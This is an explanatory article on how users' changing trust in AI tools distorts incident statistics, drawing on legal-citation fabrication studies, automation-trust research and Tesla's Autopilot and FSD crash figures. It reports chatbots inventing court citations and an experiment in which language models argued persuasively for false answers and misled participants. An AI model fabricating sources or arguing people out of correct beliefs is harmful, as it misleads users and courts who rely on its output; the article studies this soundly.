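# How changing reliance on AI tools distorts safety statistics

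## What an incident rate measures, and how users enter into it

Safety statistics for AI tools are usually based on incidents, such as crashes involving driver-assistance systems or court filings that cite invented cases. Analysts divide the number of incidents by the amount of use and treat the resulting rate as a measure of the tool's safety. The rate depends on how often the tool fails, but also on which tasks users give it and how closely they check its output. Those choices depend on how reliable users think the tool is, so the incident rate can change when their opinion does, even if the tool stays the same.

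In legal drafting, a tool improved while its incidents multiplied. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time, from late 2023 to late 2025, on the same 92 requests for legal documents. It checked the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all, against legal databases and counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The GPT-3.5 versions fabricated around 25% of their citations, and the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, still about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate.

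Meanwhile, courts kept finding more invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 116 decisions in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 979 by mid-December. The count had passed 2,000 by November 2026, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). ChatGPT began fabricating more often again after mid-2024, which may explain some of this growth. But it cannot explain the rise from a handful of known cases in 2023 to nearly a thousand at the end of 2025, because the fabrication rate fell by roughly three quarters over that period.

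These are counts, and nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many filings people draft with AI. Use has certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Most cases in the database, however, involve people who represent themselves. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to verify. The counts therefore depend not only on how often the tool fabricates citations, but also on how much people use it, what kind of document they file and how much care they take before filing.

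### Failures, incidents and exposure

A *failure* is a wrong output or action by the tool. An *incident* is a failure that nobody stopped in time and that did harm. An invented citation in a lawyer's draft is a failure, but it becomes an incident only if the lawyer doesn't delete it and it reaches the judge. *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, applies a similar test. It counts false citations as an incident because their use in real proceedings is a direct or indirect harm.

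*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or tasks run. An *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. A *crude rate* is all recorded incidents divided by all exposure, with no adjustment for the kinds of task involved. The choice of exposure unit can change how two models compare. If a new model fabricates the same share of its citations as its predecessor but writes twice as many per document, its failure rate per citation is unchanged, but the number of fabrications per document about doubles.

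*Perceived reliability* is a user's estimate of how often the tool works correctly, which may differ from how often it does. *Reliance* is what the user does based on that estimate, such as using the tool, accepting its output or leaving it unwatched. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people depend on machines, describes trust as an attitude that links the two. In this account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on is too much trouble. A survey of how much people trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what they do with it.

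### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Research on automation had names for the ways reliance goes wrong long before chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished four things:

- *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is overreliance, meaning that people rely on the automation more than its reliability warrants. It can lead them to monitor badly or to make biased decisions. The word has nothing to do with malicious use, its usual sense in AI policy.
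- *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. The common cause in their review was alarms that went off falsely.
- *Abuse* happens further up. Designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for what it does to human performance. The operator gets whatever work is left over.

Lee and See give examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The same group of people can make both errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, the rate of missed opportunities to benefit from the AI was 3.9%, and the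 AI misled people on 1.7% of opportunities.

Harm from misuse, where people rely on a tool that is wrong, may enter the tool's incident record. With disuse, people reject good help and make the mistake themselves, so it is recorded as ordinary human error, if at all. Abuse also matters to the statistics because an organization can make most of the user's choices in advance, as when a law firm requires its staff to draft with AI and cuts the time for checking.

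### The rate formula

To see how users enter into the number, sort the tool's uses into classes of task, such as easy and hard, and label each class *k*. The recorded incident rate *R* is the sum over all classes of four factors multiplied together:

**R = Σₖ wₖ × fₖ × (1 − cₖ) × rₖ**

- *wₖ* is the share of all use that falls in class *k*. The shares add up to 1, and together they make up the *task mix*.
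- *fₖ* is the *failure probability*, the chance that the tool fails on a task of that class.
- *cₖ* is the *catch rate*, the share of those failures that a person notices and stops before they do harm. The share that gets through is 1 − *cₖ*.
- *rₖ* is the *recorded share*, the share of harmful incidents that enter the data.

Within a class, the last three factors are the probabilities that the tool fails, that nobody catches the failure, and that someone records the harm. Each is conditional on the step before it, so their product is exact. The formula sums over classes because multiplying overall averages can give the wrong result. Failures on hard tasks, for example, may be both more frequent and harder to spot, in which case multiplying the average failure probability by the average share missed gives too low a figure.

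Users have most control over the task mix. They decide whether to ask for a routine letter or an appeal brief, and which roads to use driver assistance on. Employers and developers can limit these choices.

The failure probability for a class of tasks reflects the tool alone only if the class is narrow enough. If an analyst groups all legal briefs together and users start asking for harder ones, the failure probability for "briefs" rises even though the model hasn't changed, because the mix of easy and hard briefs within the class has shifted. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which sorts miles by class of road, comes with a similar warning that weather and traffic may still influence where drivers engage the system.

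The catch rate also depends mainly on users, through how much time and attention they give to checking. *Complacency* means checking less than the tool's failure rate and the stakes call for. The catch rate also depends on skill, over which users have less choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) revives the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators lose the skill to step in as the machine takes over more work. The paper cites emerging evidence that this holds for AI agents. The tool's design also affects the catch rate, since an obscure citation is harder to check than a famous one.

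Other people mostly determine the recorded share. With some exceptions, Charlotin lists a case only when a court has found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, and he notes that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger. He also does the work largely by himself. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes him as finding it "a bit too much" after his additions rose from two or three a day in September to five or six by December. If he stopped, the recorded share would drop, and so would any rate based on his list, regardless of what lawyers and chatbots were doing.

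### Three invented cases

This example uses made-up numbers to show how far behaviour alone can change the rate. It assumes every incident is recorded, so the recorded share is 1 and only the other factors matter.

| Case | Failures per 100 tasks | Share that users catch | Incidents per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Better tool, less checking | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Original tool, easy tasks only | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |

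Initially, the tool fails on 4 tasks in 100 and users catch four out of five failures, which leaves 0.8 incidents per 100 tasks. The developer then halves the number of failures. Users notice that the tool rarely goes wrong and check its work less carefully, so they catch only half of the remaining failures. The incident rate rises by 25%, to 1.0 per 100 tasks, even though the tool fails half as often. If users had kept checking as carefully as before, the rate would have fallen to 0.4.

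The break-even point in this example is a catch rate of 60%. A drop from 80% to 60% doubles the share of failures that users miss, from 20% to 40%, which cancels out the halving of failures. When users check very carefully to begin with, a much smaller drop has the same effect. If they catch 98% of failures, a drop to 96% cancels out a twofold improvement in the tool.

In the last case, users come to rely on the tool less. Suppose the original tool's 4% failure rate was an average over equal numbers of easy tasks, on which it fails 1% of the time, and hard tasks, on which it fails 7% of the time. After a widely reported accident, frightened users use the tool only for easy tasks and check its work more carefully, catching 90% of failures. The incident rate falls to 0.1 per 100 tasks, so the tool looks eight times safer even though it hasn't changed. The shift to easy tasks accounts for a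 factor of four and the extra checking for a factor of two, but neither change is visible in the crude rate.

The evidence is mixed on how often real users relax enough to cancel an improvement in a tool. The experiment closest to the middle row is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications and randomly gave some an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others one that was right about 75% of the time, telling them which they had. Recruiters with the better AI followed it more often (74% against 53% of the time) and spent less time on each application, but the two groups' final decisions were indistinguishable in accuracy. The tool's ten extra percentage points of accuracy had disappeared from the joint result. Recruiters with the better AI did somewhat worse on a ten-point score that also took account of confidence, but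 this difference was at the edge of statistical significance, so the evidence that the better AI made results worse is weak. Too much trust doesn't fully explain the result either, because these recruiters were right about 74% of the time and would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

### Three questions for one number

People tend to quote an incident rate as if it settled how safe a tool is. That can mean at least three different things:

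- **Reliability on fixed tasks.** How often does the tool fail if the tasks stay the same? This is what a developer needs to know when comparing two versions. Liu and colleagues measured it with their 92 prompts.
- **Harm per use.** How much harm comes from each task or mile, given what people now use the tool for and how they check it? An insurer would want this figure, and so would a court deciding whether to warn litigants.
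- **Total harm.** How much more or less harm is there because the tool is available? A regulator thinking about a ban or a subsidy has to estimate this, and it includes harm in work that people do without the tool.

Whether a rate is distorted depends on which of these it is meant to measure. In the invented cases, the rate rose from 0.8 to 1.0 even though the tool had become twice as reliable, so it is badly wrong as a measure of reliability. It is still correct as a measure of harm per use, because each task carried more risk than before. An analyst who adjusted the figure for the drop in checking would hide a real danger from the people exposed to it.

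Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a related point about automated driving in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US rules require companies to report certain crashes, which helps to spot problems. But a system that drives more miles or on harder roads has more opportunities to crash, so crash counts alone cannot rank systems. They write that "the denominator defines the question", and recommend that evaluators state the claim before asking what data could support it, instead of starting from whatever data exist, as is common.

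Total harm is the hardest of the three to measure, because the tool's incident rate leaves out harm that people cause when working without it. In the example of the frightened users, if people working by hand cause 1 incident per 100 easy tasks and 3 per 100 hard ones, 50 tasks of each kind would lead to 2.0 incidents without the tool and 0.8 with the original tool handling them all. After the scare, the tool handles the 50 easy tasks and causes 0.05 incidents, while people do the 50 hard ones by hand and cause 1.5. Total harm nearly doubles, from 0.8 to 1.55, because people stopped using the tool for hard tasks, even though the tool's own incident rate falls to an eighth of what it was.

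A higher volume of tasks can also increase total harm. At 0.8 incidents per 100 tasks, the original tool causes less total harm than working by hand only if its convenience doesn't lead people to take on more than 250 tasks for every 100 they used to do. Liu and colleagues expect something like this in the courts, where easier drafting is likely to bring more filings and therefore more citations to check, even if each citation is more likely to be real.

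## How people judge a tool's reliability and decide whether to use it

Users estimate a tool's reliability by watching it work, hearing about it from colleagues or reading what it is meant to do. Lee and See describe a loop between this estimate and use of the tool. When deciding whether to use it, people weigh their trust in it against other considerations, such as their workload and their confidence in doing the job by hand. Those who use the tool see how it performs and can revise their estimate, while those who don't may learn nothing more about it.

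### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the evidence for this account comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) summarises the design. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and switch easily between the two. One subsystem failed periodically under either kind of control. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant manually.

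Trust fell after faults, but not all at once. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effect of a fault was spread over several trials. After a temporary fault, trust declined and then recovered. If the fault continued, trust kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Lee and See note that a first-order differential equation can describe these changes. A simple equation of this kind is:

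**dT/dt = (T\* − T) / τ**

Here *T* is current trust, *T\** is the level that the tool's present performance would eventually produce, and *τ* is a time constant that sets how slowly trust adjusts. Trust moves about 63% of the way to its new level after one time constant and about 95% after three. Use that depends on trust therefore lags behind changes in quality, and for some time after an improvement, people treat the tool as if it were still the old version.

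In practice, recovery was also incomplete. Lee and See suggest this may be because an operator who has switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done. People also trust a system less than its later performance warrants if it started out unreliable and then improved, while their trust holds up better if it started well and then declined. Two tools that are equally reliable today can therefore have different reputations.

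Loss of trust depends on more than the damage a fault does. In similar plant experiments, Muir and Moray found that signs of incompetence reduced trust even when they did not affect the plant's output. A small fault with unpredictable results also reduced trust more than a large but constant error, which operators could learn to correct for.

Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true. Lee's statistical model of trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. The bias terms contributed to that fit, so trust and self-confidence alone would predict less. Dzindolet and colleagues note that participants rarely changed a subsystem's setting during a session, even after it failed.

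When operators did switch, they moved away from automation more often than towards it. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators moved to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances affected manual control instead, very few switched to automatic, and the rest kept manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

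People can misjudge their own ability as badly as they misjudge a tool's. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose performance was based on their own behaviour and exactly as good as theirs. In another study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. If this holds more widely, the most self-confident users are the first to stop using a tool after a visible failure. The remaining users are less sure they could do the task themselves, and this change in who uses the tool can itself change the incident rate.

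### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is *overtrust*, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is *distrust*, which can lead to disuse. They also describe the *resolution* of trust, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Resolution is poor when large differences in performance produce only small differences in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system, or its performance at a particular moment.

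A user can estimate a tool's average accuracy correctly and still make bad decisions about when to use it. Suppose a tool gets 98% of easy tasks right and 70% of hard ones, and a user gives it equal numbers of each. A user who believes the tool is right 84% of the time is correct overall, but if they apply that figure to every task, they will trust the tool too little on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. If they can do either kind of task with 80% accuracy, they will hand over both and do worse on the hard ones than they would have alone.

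People can learn such distinctions when the display shows them. In the plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A chat assistant makes the distinctions harder to learn because it answers easy and hard questions in the same window, often in the same confident tone.

Knowing how often people accept a tool's advice is not enough to tell whether they rely on it at the right times. A high acceptance rate could come from careful users of an excellent tool or careless users of a poor one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on tools appropriately. In these studies, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so measuring either requires knowing whether the advice was correct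 in each case. Nearly all the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about how well professionals judge tools in their own field.

### Rejecting a tool that would help

In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people turned down a much better aid. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, for about three quarters of a second each. Around half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. Participants said whether they had seen one and how confident they were, and then saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, the researchers offered a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Participants had to choose in advance whether their own answers or the detector's would count.

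Even among participants who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers over the detector's. In a related experiment, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. Almost a quarter of participants in one experiment explained in writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

The result reversed when people saw the detector's answer first. In that experiment, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and participants knew the figure. They answered wrongly with an estimated probability of 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Whichever detector they had, they erred more by following bad advice than by ignoring good advice. The comparison is imperfect because one experiment measured a single choice at the end and the other measured judgements throughout. People would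 also have made some of the errors without any aid. But it suggests that people may reject a tool when they have to choose it explicitly and still defer to it when its answer is already on the screen.

People are more likely to reject a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost more confidence in the algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake.

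Rejecting an aid is sometimes correct. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled results from 20 studies and estimated that people did worse with an aid less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. This is an average over many tasks, and the break-even point depends on how well people do alone and how serious the errors are. Wickens and Dixon also concluded that people under heavy workload depended on imperfect aids anyway, to save attention for other tasks, so the break-even point doesn't mark when people stop using an aid. Lee and See report several estimates of the reliability below which trust drops sharply, ranging from 60% to 90% depending on the system and its context.

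### False alarms

Users of a warning system may hear many more false alarms than correct ones even if the system is good. Suppose a hazard occurs on 100 out of 100,000 trips. A warning system detects 99 of these hazards and gives a false alarm on 2% of the other trips. Of its about 2,100 alarms, roughly 2,000 will be false. Drivers will therefore find that about 95% of the alarms are wrong, although the system misses only one hazard in a hundred.

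After false alarms, people respond to warnings more slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dzindolet and colleagues recount that Parasuraman and Riley collected real cases in which people ignored warnings they didn't trust, with disastrous results. Perceived reliability affects people's responses separately from the actual error rate. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the slower responses. More urgent warnings also increased compliance despite a high rate of false alarms.

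A designer who reduces false alarms by making a system less sensitive may therefore improve safety, if drivers start responding to its alarms again. But the change can reduce safety if the system then misses too many hazards. The designer cannot tell which effect is larger from the detector's accuracy alone.

### Learning to trust language models

In the plant and with warning systems, operators could usually see what went wrong. Users of language models often ask about things they don't know, so they may not notice an error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people's reliance changes in this situation. Participants first answered 30 questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In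 the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who adopted the language model's answer in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Correct answers revealed? | Model had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
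|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The rates in different experiments are not directly comparable because the final question varied. The first two experiments used a question that participants felt unsure about. Experiment 3, the strictest test, randomly assigned 420 students to the conditions and used the question that each had answered correctly with most confidence. With feedback, 67% followed the model that had been right and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

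The 67% figure also measures harm. The model argued for a falsehood in every final conversation of Experiment 3, so two thirds of the people who had seen it give good advice four times gave up a correct answer they had been confident in. They had judged its record accurately, and this made them more likely to be misled by its next error.

In the early conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback accepted 81% of true claims but only 48% of false ones when the model disagreed with them. But resisting individual falsehoods didn't make them more sceptical of the model later. Even participants who learned to distrust a model sometimes kept following it. In Experiment 1, participants rated the model that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its final answer.

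In Experiment 4, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, 83% of people adopted the model's answer the first time it disagreed with them, against 50% for human advisers. After the model had given four correct answers, 90% adopted its answer, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in language models more than they gain it. That conclusion needs qualifying, because early advice in the experiment was true more often than the final advice. In a comparison that allowed for this, a good record raised adoption of the model's answer from 74% to 90%, although the result was weaker with a different baseline.

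Mistakes also reduced agreement with the model more than agreement with human advisers. Final agreement was 35 percentage points lower for a model that had been right half the time than for one that had always been right. For human advisers, the gap was 6 points and not significant. This fits the finding of Dietvorst and his co-authors, although the human advisers often explained even correct answers badly.

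These experiments probably overstate how persuasive ordinary errors are. The researchers instructed the models to argue as effectively as possible for an assigned answer, true or false, and participants earned nothing for being right. The interaction also took place in one session, whereas real users may spend months with an assistant.

### When people revise their beliefs

Feedback on an AI's answers doesn't always change how reliable people say it is. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks with AI help, covering grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been correct and then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the estimate didn't change.

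The study compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, which shows how far a consistent reasoner would move. Suppose the user's initial estimate is *p* and has the weight of *S* earlier observations. After *c* correct answers and *f* failures, the new estimate is:

**(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)**

If a user initially estimates that a tool is right 80% of the time, and gives that estimate the weight of 10 observed answers, one correct answer raises the estimate to 81.8%, while one failure lowers it to 72.7%. The failure has four times the effect because it was less expected. If the user starts at 95%, a failure has 19 times the effect of a correct answer. A sharp loss of trust after an error can therefore be rational. It becomes a mistake when people react more strongly than the evidence warrants, or stop using a tool that is still better than they are.

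On average, participants changed their estimates about half as much as the benchmark. They left many estimates unchanged and revised a smaller number substantially, by almost as much as the benchmark. They were more likely to revise an estimate after a surprising outcome, and somewhat more likely to do so after a failure than after a correct answer, even when controlling for surprise.

People whose estimates of an AI's accuracy never change may still have learned something about it. Biswas and colleagues note that participants may have rounded their answers, grown tired or felt a change too small to report. But participants whose estimates never moved ended an average of 29.5 percentage points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others, so their estimates didn't stay the same simply because they were accurate from the start.

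### Hidden failures

Users can revise their beliefs only in response to failures they learn about. Suppose a tool fails with probability *q*, and the user finds out about a share *v* of those failures and counts every other answer as correct. With enough experience, perceived reliability approaches 1 − *q* × *v*, while actual reliability is 1 − *q*.

A tool that fails 5% of the time in obvious ways will seem 95% reliable. One that fails 10% of the time, but whose user discovers only a fifth of the failures, will seem 98% reliable. A user who believes they are right 96% of the time would do the work by hand rather than use the first tool, but would use the second, which fails twice as often.

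An update can have the same effect if it makes errors more plausible without making them rarer. If a tool still fails 10% of the time but users notice only a fifth of the failures instead of half, its perceived reliability rises from 95% to 98%. Growing use is therefore weak evidence that a tool has improved. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so growing use may also lead to less checking, which would hide more failures.

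In the language-model experiments, participants who got no feedback kept relying heavily on a model that was always wrong, but in Experiment 2 their reliance did not rise over the five conversations. The evidence that hidden errors sustain reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase it.

When errors become more visible, the reverse happens. People who draft a court filing with AI and never look up the cases will learn of an invented citation only if an opponent or a judge finds it. When courts begin to check more citations, some of these users will discover that the tool was less reliable than they thought. They may then use it less or check it more, even if it is inventing citations less often.

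## How trust changes the tasks a tool is given

Drivers who are unsure of a driver-assistance system may use it only on quiet motorways. If it does well there, they may start to use it in town, where crashes are more frequent per mile whoever is driving. The system's unadjusted crash rate then goes up, even if the system drives as well as before.

The task mix can therefore make a tool look safer than it is when people use it mostly for easy tasks, and can hide a real improvement once they move on to harder ones. Tesla's figures show both effects, because the company has published crash rates since 2018 and now also reports miles and collisions for each type of road.

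### Tesla's miles-per-crash reports

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In its first quarterly safety report, in October 2018, Tesla said it had recorded one crash or near miss for every 3.34 million miles with Autopilot engaged and one for every 1.92 million miles without it. The company compared both figures with a national rate of one crash per 492,000 miles.

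The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla touts Autopilot’s safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans* reports that statisticians objected to the comparison. Tesla recommended Autopilot mainly for limited-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, while the other two figures covered all kinds of driving. Tesla owners also had higher incomes and newer cars than the average driver.

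Tesla kept publishing unadjusted crash rates. For the first quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 7.44 million miles driven with Autopilot and one per 1.51 million miles without it. InsideEVs was still asking how many of the Autopilot miles were on highways.

### Goodall's adjustment for freeway driving

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads it was used on. Across the eleven quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021, Teslas on Autopilot averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on.

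Goodall needed two numbers that Tesla hadn't published, so he took them from other studies. MIT researchers had recorded everyday driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In those cars, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven by hand. In a larger study of 3,500 American drivers, participants crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

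The first quarter of 2021 shows how the method works. Autopilot's crude rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *x* is its unknown rate on freeways, its rate elsewhere is 2.01*x*, and the two have to average out to the published figure:

**0.93*x* + 0.07 × 2.01*x* = 23.9**

This gives Autopilot rates of about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. Goodall averaged them using the national mix from the larger study, 28% freeway and 72% other roads, and got 38.6. The rate for manual driving hardly changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving was already close to that mix. In that quarter, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters it fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot came out slightly worse than manual driving.

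The 10% is uncertain because it depends heavily on the borrowed ratio of 2.01. Under the same method, a ratio of about 2.3 would eliminate Autopilot's advantage. Tesla's 2025 figures for manual driving imply a ratio of about 3.5, although they come from newer cars and use a different definition of a highway. In the larger study, however, crashes that set off an airbag were about equally common on both kinds of road. Using that ratio would leave Autopilot 47% ahead, but the study contained only around nine such crashes. Goodall's calculation therefore shows that freeway use could explain most or all of the claimed advantage, but it cannot establish how much was left.

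Goodall also had to apply the same 93% to every quarter, because the MIT data came from early 2018. If drivers later grew more confident and began using Autopilot on smaller roads, he corrected the later quarters too much. An analyst needs the mix of roads for each period to detect such a change.

### How FSD use moved off the highway

Tesla has since provided those figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that handles junctions, turns and traffic lights but still requires a driver to supervise it. They appear in the evidence dashboard Tesla prepared for European regulators. The dashboard sorts North American miles into highways, arterials (main through roads), urban collectors (busy roads within towns) and local access roads. The figures cover January to October of 2024 and 2025, so the last period in each year is October alone.

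| Period | Highway share of FSD miles | Highway share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 73.2% | 45.7% |
| Q2 2024 | 69.3% | 45.7% |
| Q3 2024 | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| October 2024 | 65.8% | 45.1% |
| Q1 2025 | 64.1% | 45.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 63.0% | 45.7% |
| October 2025 | 61.6% | 44.9% |

In Teslas with active safety features, the highway share of manually driven miles stayed near 45%, so the fall in FSD's highway share doesn't reflect a general change in where Tesla owners drive. Over the same period, the share of FSD miles on local access roads rose from 2.3% to 4.7%.

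Tesla attributes the change between the two years to version 13 of the software, which it released at the end of 2024. That can explain only part of the trend, because almost two thirds of the fall in highway share had already happened by October 2024.

Earlier updates may also have made FSD better at driving in town, or added features that let drivers use it in more places. Drivers may have come to trust it more, whether or not it had improved. Tesla favours a mixture of these explanations and writes that drivers "are becoming more comfortable using it". FSD mileage also quadrupled between the first and second quarters of 2024, so many of the later miles may come from new users with different habits. Better performance, new features and growing trust would all move FSD miles off the highway, and nobody can separate their effects using these figures because the dashboard doesn't measure what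 drivers believed.

A change in the mix of roads can raise FSD's crude collision rate even if FSD is just as safe on each class of road. By a calculation from Tesla's figures, if the rate on each class had stayed at its 2025 level throughout and only the mix had changed, the crude rate would have risen by 19%, from 0.172 major collisions per million miles in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.204 in October 2025.

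The shift toward non-highway driving seems to have continued. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, reports that the non-highway share in Tesla's safety reports rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. At the 2025 collision rates, this would raise the crude rate by about another 7%. The post argues that FSD is getting less safe because crashes are growing faster than miles, but a move into cities would produce some of that growth anyway.

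### Direct standardisation

If an analyst knows a tool's rate in each class of task, *direct standardisation* can remove the effect of a difference in mix between those classes. The analyst averages the tool's rates using the comparison group's mix instead of the tool's own:

**Standardised rate = Σₖ vₖ × Rₖ**

Here *Rₖ* is the tool's recorded incident rate in class *k*, and *vₖ* is the share of the comparison group's use in that class. The result is the *standardised rate*, the rate the tool would have if its use had the same task mix as the comparison group's. Goodall couldn't calculate this directly because Tesla published only one Autopilot rate per quarter, so he inferred the rates for each type of road.

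The dashboard gives FSD's collision rates per million miles in North America for January to October 2025. It defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset.

| Road class | FSD share of miles | FSD major collisions | FSD rate | Manual share of miles | Manual major collisions | Manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 142 | 0.118 | 45.7% | 2,430 | 0.213 |
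| Arterial | 10.5% | 29 | 0.144 | 10.0% | 1,153 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 162 | 0.383 | 33.0% | 6,275 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 49 | 0.597 | 11.3% | 2,810 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 382 | 0.200 | 100% | 12,668 | 0.507 |

FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or 0.200 per million miles. Manual driving with active safety features had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, or 0.507 per million. The crude ratio of the two rates is 0.39, which suggests that driving with FSD leads to 61% fewer major collisions per mile.

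But local roads, where FSD's collision rate was five times its highway rate, made up 11% of manual miles and only 4% of FSD miles. Applying FSD's rates to the manual mix gives:

**(0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) = 0.262**

The standardised ratio is 0.262 ÷ 0.507, or 0.52, so FSD's advantage falls from 61% to 48%. Tesla does not report this ratio, which is calculated from its figures. The company instead compares FSD with manual driving separately on each class of road, which also avoids the problem. In those comparisons, FSD's rate was 40% to 69% lower.

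An analyst could also apply the manual rates to FSD's mix of roads, which would compare FSD with manual driving on the roads where people now use FSD. The ratio is then 0.51, so the choice of mix makes little difference here. It would matter more if FSD did much better than manual driving on some roads and worse on others.

This second calculation also shows that if FSD had been as safe as manual driving on every class of road, its crude rate would still have been 22% lower, because drivers used it more on highways.

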